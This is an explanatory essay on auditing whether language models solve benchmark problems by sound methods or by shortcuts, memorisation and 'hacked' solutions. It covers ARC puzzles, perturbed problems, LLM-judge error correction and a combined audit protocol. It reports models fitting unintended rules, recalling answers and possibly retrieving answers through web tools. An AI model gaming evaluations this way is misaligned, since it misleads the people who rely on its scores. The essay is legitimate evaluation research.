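On accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people. Its rules suggest that it relied more often than people did on features the designers hadn't intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, in a run without Python, proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits all the worked examples, but it gave the wrong grid on the test.

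The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks in the table. The team couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. Probably only some of them were. People also saw coloured pictures, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given grids of numbers would use similar shortcuts.

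In a further experiment that didn't depend on classifying rules, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#" in the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two better-known collections of the same kind. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so the change shouldn't matter to a solver that has found the intended rule. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the loss may come from having to read unfamiliar symbols, but GPT-5.2 was clearly relying in some way on the usual digits. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them.

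Accuracy can also understate how often a model identifies the intended rule. When o3 received the ConceptARC puzzles as images, 29.2% of its grids were correct, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It seems to have recognised many of the concepts but failed to produce the correct grid, often because it got the grid's size wrong.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, followed up with 1,600 new puzzles, which models can't have memorised. Each has ten test grids, so a rule that works by coincidence on one is likely to fail on another. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model tested, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

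As with the strict score in VAR-MATH, the second figure is low partly because every version has to be right. A model with an independent 63.5% chance on each version would get all of them right only about 1% of the time. If the best result is close to 24%, the model must have had a rule for some puzzles that worked on nearly every grid. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations group puzzles by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the specific rules differ. The models therefore have some general concepts, though not always the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

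### Newer scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Newer models score much higher on Humanity's Last Exam than the models in the audit did. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. Nobody appears to have published an audit of whether these models derived their answers.

Anthropic does take measures against a different problem: a model with web access could look up the answers. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic published a blocklist of sources for the exam. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the tests, describes the check used for the earlier Mythos Preview. Another model read all the transcripts of runs with tools and flagged any that seemed to have retrieved an answer, and confirmed cases were counted as wrong.

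Such a review would not catch a formula that the model remembered from training or a candidate answer that it never compared with the alternatives. The tools also include code execution, which makes numerical search much easier. In the six-primes problem, a short program could replace all the arithmetic the model had to write out and would be more reliable. An audit of the newer scores would therefore have to distinguish searches that establish the answer from guesses that merely fit. Ren and colleagues' category of numerical search does not make this distinction.

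## Estimating the share of each kind

An accuracy score can't show how many of a model's correct answers came from step-by-step computation. A model that solves 60 of 100 problems might have computed all 60 answers, or computed 30 and reached the other 30 through shortcuts. A larger benchmark would measure accuracy more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the split. Nwadike and colleagues treat a score on its own as the weakest of three levels of evidence about reasoning. The middle level adds an untested chain of thought, and the highest adds a check of its steps.

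Estimating the split takes a second measurement, one on which computed answers and shortcuts behave differently.

### Solving the changed problem

One such measurement comes from changing each solved problem and trying the model again. Let r be the share of solved problems that the model still solves after the change. Let c be that share among the answers it originally computed, and s the share among those it reached by a shortcut. If q is the proportion of shortcuts among the solved problems, then

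r = (1 − q)c + qs

and solving for q gives

q = (c − r) / (c − s)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r = 0.80 and s = 0.10. If c is 0.95, the shortcut share is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. If c is 0.85, the share is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7%. If c is 0.80, the share is zero. The test result is the same in all three cases, so the estimate depends on the value assumed for c, the rate at which computed answers survive.

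Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, in effect use the special case c = 1 and s = 0, where q = 1 − r. They multiply q by accuracy to get a memorisation score, the share of all problems that a model solves but doesn't solve consistently after a small change. In their puzzles, each person either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave), and the solver has to work out who is which. On training puzzles with eight people, fine-tuned models had memorisation scores of around 50%.

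When the researchers reversed the roles so that knights lied, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B got almost every puzzle wrong, and its memorisation score rose to about 80%. They suspect that the model associates knights with honesty and ignored the new definition. If so, c was far below 1 for this change, and the higher score doesn't mean that the model had memorised more puzzles.

### Why computed answers fail and shortcuts survive

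Some computed answers fail on a second try by chance. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looked at eight problems chosen because one version of a model had solved each of them at least once in 16 attempts. That version's accuracy was 9.4% in those attempts, but 3.6% with 256 attempts at the same problems. Choosing problems that a model has just solved also selects for lucky successes, so some drop in accuracy is to be expected on any second try.

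The changed problems may also be harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main part of GSM-Symbolic, the Apple test with new names and numbers, on 20 open models. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for half of those 8 models. The test has only 100 original questions, so it could easily miss a real loss, and the other 12 models may still use shortcuts. But memorisation can't account for all of the drop in accuracy.

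A shortcut can also give the right answer after a question is changed. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on arithmetic with altered rules, and in 19.8% of its questions the altered rule happens to give the ordinary answer. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8% on one version of the test and 0% once the researchers removed those questions, so it had apparently ignored the altered rule every time.

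A more serious problem is that a model may recall an answer it could also have computed. A model that remembers that Alicia rides 27 miles may still work out 30 when the speeds change. For a strong model, s could therefore be 0.5 or higher. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.80, increasing s from 0.10 to 0.50 raises the estimated share from 18% to 33%. If s is set close to 0, the formula mostly counts answers the model could not have reached without a shortcut, and misses those where it used a shortcut but could have computed the answer.

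The renaming test that Helff and colleagues used on train puzzles avoids most of this, because c = 1 for general rules and s = 0 for lists of names. On the five hardest levels, GPT-5 Nano gave a real rule for 3% of the puzzles and a shortcut for 74%, so r is 3/77 and the shortcut share is about 96%.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Where changing the problem isn't practical, the usual alternative is a judge that reads the solution, and its mistakes need a similar correction. Let θ be the true share of hacked solutions, a the share of hacked solutions that the judge flags, and b the share of clean solutions that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is

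p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

which gives

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s for medical screening tests. In Ren and colleagues' audit of science solutions, the panel caught 61% of the hacked solutions and flagged 17% of the clean ones. It flagged 32.4% of all solutions, so the corrected share of hacked solutions is (0.324 − 0.17) / (0.61 − 0.17), or about 35%.

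The corrected share necessarily matches the experts' figure of 35.2%, because all these rates come from the same labelled solutions, of which 103 were hacked and 190 clean. The panel flagged 63 of the hacked solutions and 32 of the clean ones. Applying the correction to those counts can only return the original 103 out of 293, so the match is no evidence that the correction works elsewhere.

Ren and colleagues treat their reported rates as lower bounds, but whether that holds depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are hacked. With the same error rates, the panel would catch 61 of them and wrongly flag 153 of the 900 clean ones. It would report 21% when the truth was 10%. The two kinds of error cancel out when

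θ = b / (b + 1 − a) = 0.17 / 0.56

or about 30%. If those error rates carry over, a flagged rate is a lower bound only when the true rate is above 30%. Of the eleven models in the main audit, only GPT-4.1 had more than 30% of its correct answers flagged.

The same error rates can't hold for every set of solutions, though. The panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, but a 17% false-alarm rate would have produced more flags than that even if every answer were clean, so the formula gives an impossible true share of −20%. Part of the reason is that the voting rule was stricter for Gemini's solutions. False alarms are also rarer on easy problems. The panel flagged only about 13 of the 603 textbook solutions, while a 17% false-alarm rate would have produced about 100 flags.

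This uncertainty greatly affects the results. The panel flagged 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers. The corrected share is about 9% if b = 0.17 and about 32% if b = 0.02.

Ren and colleagues probably overestimated both a and b because they labelled so many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating a judge's error rates on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample and weighted accordingly.

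Ren and colleagues tried a second correction, which suits their sampling better. For the three strongest models at the time, the earlier judge flagged about 13% of physics solutions. Experts confirmed 54% of its physics flags and found hacking in 17% of the solutions it had passed. The estimated share of physics solutions with hacking is therefore 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. The estimates for mathematics and chemistry also rose.

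For those three models, the claim of a lower bound is therefore better supported than the 30% threshold suggests, although this correction used the earlier judge rather than the final panel. The experts labelled no solutions from the other eight models. The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common hacking is, so the second correction may not apply to those models either.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unstable when a − b is small, because it divides every error by that difference. The difference is 0.44 for the whole panel, but the figures for chemistry imply only about 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by about five points.

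Fiedler also compared two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent difference was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the more accurate one is worse. The audit's ranking of GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and Gemini could be wrong for the same reason.

### Why harder problems bring both more shortcuts and more useful chains

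Findings about difficulty seem to conflict. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that models follow an altered step more often on harder tasks, which suggests that their answers depend more on their chains there. But the audit and the train puzzles both showed more shortcuts on harder problems.

They concern different questions, one about the role of the chain and the other about the soundness of the method, and an answer can depend on a shortcut in the chain. For example, the model that recalled thallium sulfate and checked one percentage wrote its candidate down, and changing that candidate to thallium nitrate might well have changed the answer.

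An invented example shows how both shares can rise together. Suppose a model tries 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones:

| Solved problems | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method, decorative chain | 80 | 4 |
| Sound method, load-bearing chain | 8 | 22 |
| Shortcut, decorative chain | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut, load-bearing chain | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 40 |

The share of solutions whose answer depends on the written chain of reasoning rises from 9% to 85%, and the share of shortcuts rises from 2% to 35%. A plausible cause is that a hard problem takes more work than the model can do without writing, so it has to write out either a derivation or a search for a candidate answer that fits.

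Difficulty also means something slightly different in each study. Jia and Mu measure it by how often the model succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma, followed errors more often on all three datasets. They altered only solutions with correct answers. On hard tasks, those solutions probably come disproportionately from questions near the limit of the model's ability. The audit compared problems from different sources and included solutions with wrong answers. Altering steps in solutions that experts had already labelled as hacked or clean would test the explanation directly.

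### What each measure can detect

The same distinction applies to the other estimation methods, since none of them measures both the soundness of the model's approach and the role of its chain of thought.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and pass@k | Whether the model can reach the answer | How it got there | Final answers |
| Completing partial problems | Memorised benchmark text | Whether the model used that memory to answer | A model that continues raw text, ideally a base model |
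| New numbers | Answers the model could only recall | Memorised formulas, and recall by a model that can also compute | Final answers |
| Renaming | Answers tied to particular names | Shortcuts based on other features | Answers in the form of a rule, and a program to check them |
| Forced answering, CIR and TRACE | Answers settled early | Whether an early answer was recalled, computed or guessed | Control over the chain; CIR also needs answer probabilities |
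| Editing or resampling steps | Steps that affect the answer | Whether the method is sound, and steps the model can replace | Control over the chain |
| Probes and circuit tracing | Intermediate results inside the network | Whether the model uses what a probe finds; computation that a trace can't explain | Activations and usually weights |
| Judges of written solutions | Bypassed or invalid steps | Recall behind a tidy derivation | The full solution, and expert labels to measure errors |

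### A combined protocol

For a benchmark with numerical answers, researchers could combine tests on problems with changed numbers, a judge's assessments and interventions on the chain of thought. Suppose an open model solves 300 of 500 competition problems on its first attempt (all figures in this example are invented).

The researchers give the model each problem it solved two more times, once unchanged and once with new numbers. They leave out any new version that has the same answer as the original. They do the same with problems of similar difficulty written after the model's training data ended. The model solves 120 of these.

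| | Benchmark | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at first | 300 | 120 |
| Solved again, unchanged | 93% | 93% |
| Solved with new numbers | 82% | 90% |

The model can't have memorised the answers to the new problems, so its 90% score on them is an estimate of c. Of the 18 points lost on the benchmark, about 7 are chance and 3 come from harder numbers. The remaining 8 points suggest recall. If s is 0, the shortcut share is 0.08 / 0.90, or 9%, and if s is 0.5, it is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the share could be from 1% to 17% if s is 0, and from 3% to 37% if s is 0.5. These ranges are wide mostly because there are so few problems, and adding more to both sets would narrow them.

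Next, a judge reads the 300 correct solutions. The researchers can test the judge beforehand by deleting the last quarter of a chain and leaving the correct answer in place, a method from *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). A judge that accepts such solutions is probably relying on the answer rather than the steps.

Suppose the judge flags 54 of 300 solutions. Experts label all 54 and a random 82 of the other 246. They confirm that 38 of the flagged solutions are hacked and find 8 more among the 82, which suggests 24 among the 246. The estimate is therefore 62 hacked solutions, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 25%. The experts label solutions from the model and benchmark under study, so the researchers don't have to rely on error rates measured elsewhere.

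Comparing the two tests is more useful than adding the 21% to the 9%, which would count some solutions twice. Suppose the model solves the version with new numbers for 55% of the hacked solutions and 89% of the clean ones. At the expected 90%, it would have solved the new version for about 22 more hacked solutions and 2 more clean ones, so nearly all the unexplained failures are in solutions that the experts also rejected. The 34 hacked solutions for which the model still solves the new version could involve a search that works for any numbers, or an answer that the model recalled but could also compute.

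The last step is to make the model answer without a chain of thought. It solves 75 of the 300 original problems this way, and 48 of those 75 when the numbers are changed. It can probably compute the answers to those 48 internally. The other 27 may include problems whose original answers it recalled, but also problems where its calculation with the new numbers failed by chance.

For the 225 problems that need a chain, the researchers change a number in one step, make the model answer immediately after the last step that uses it, and check whether the answer changes as it should. The share of edits that have the expected effect is what Nwadike and colleagues call the intervention faithfulness rate. If this rate is 70% for clean solutions and 60% for hacked ones, many of the shortcuts are in the written steps, where a reader could find them.

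The researchers can then report a range for each of the four combinations of method and chain. If a commercial model's developer withholds the raw chain, the researchers can still change the numbers and judge the published solutions, but they can't complete the last step.
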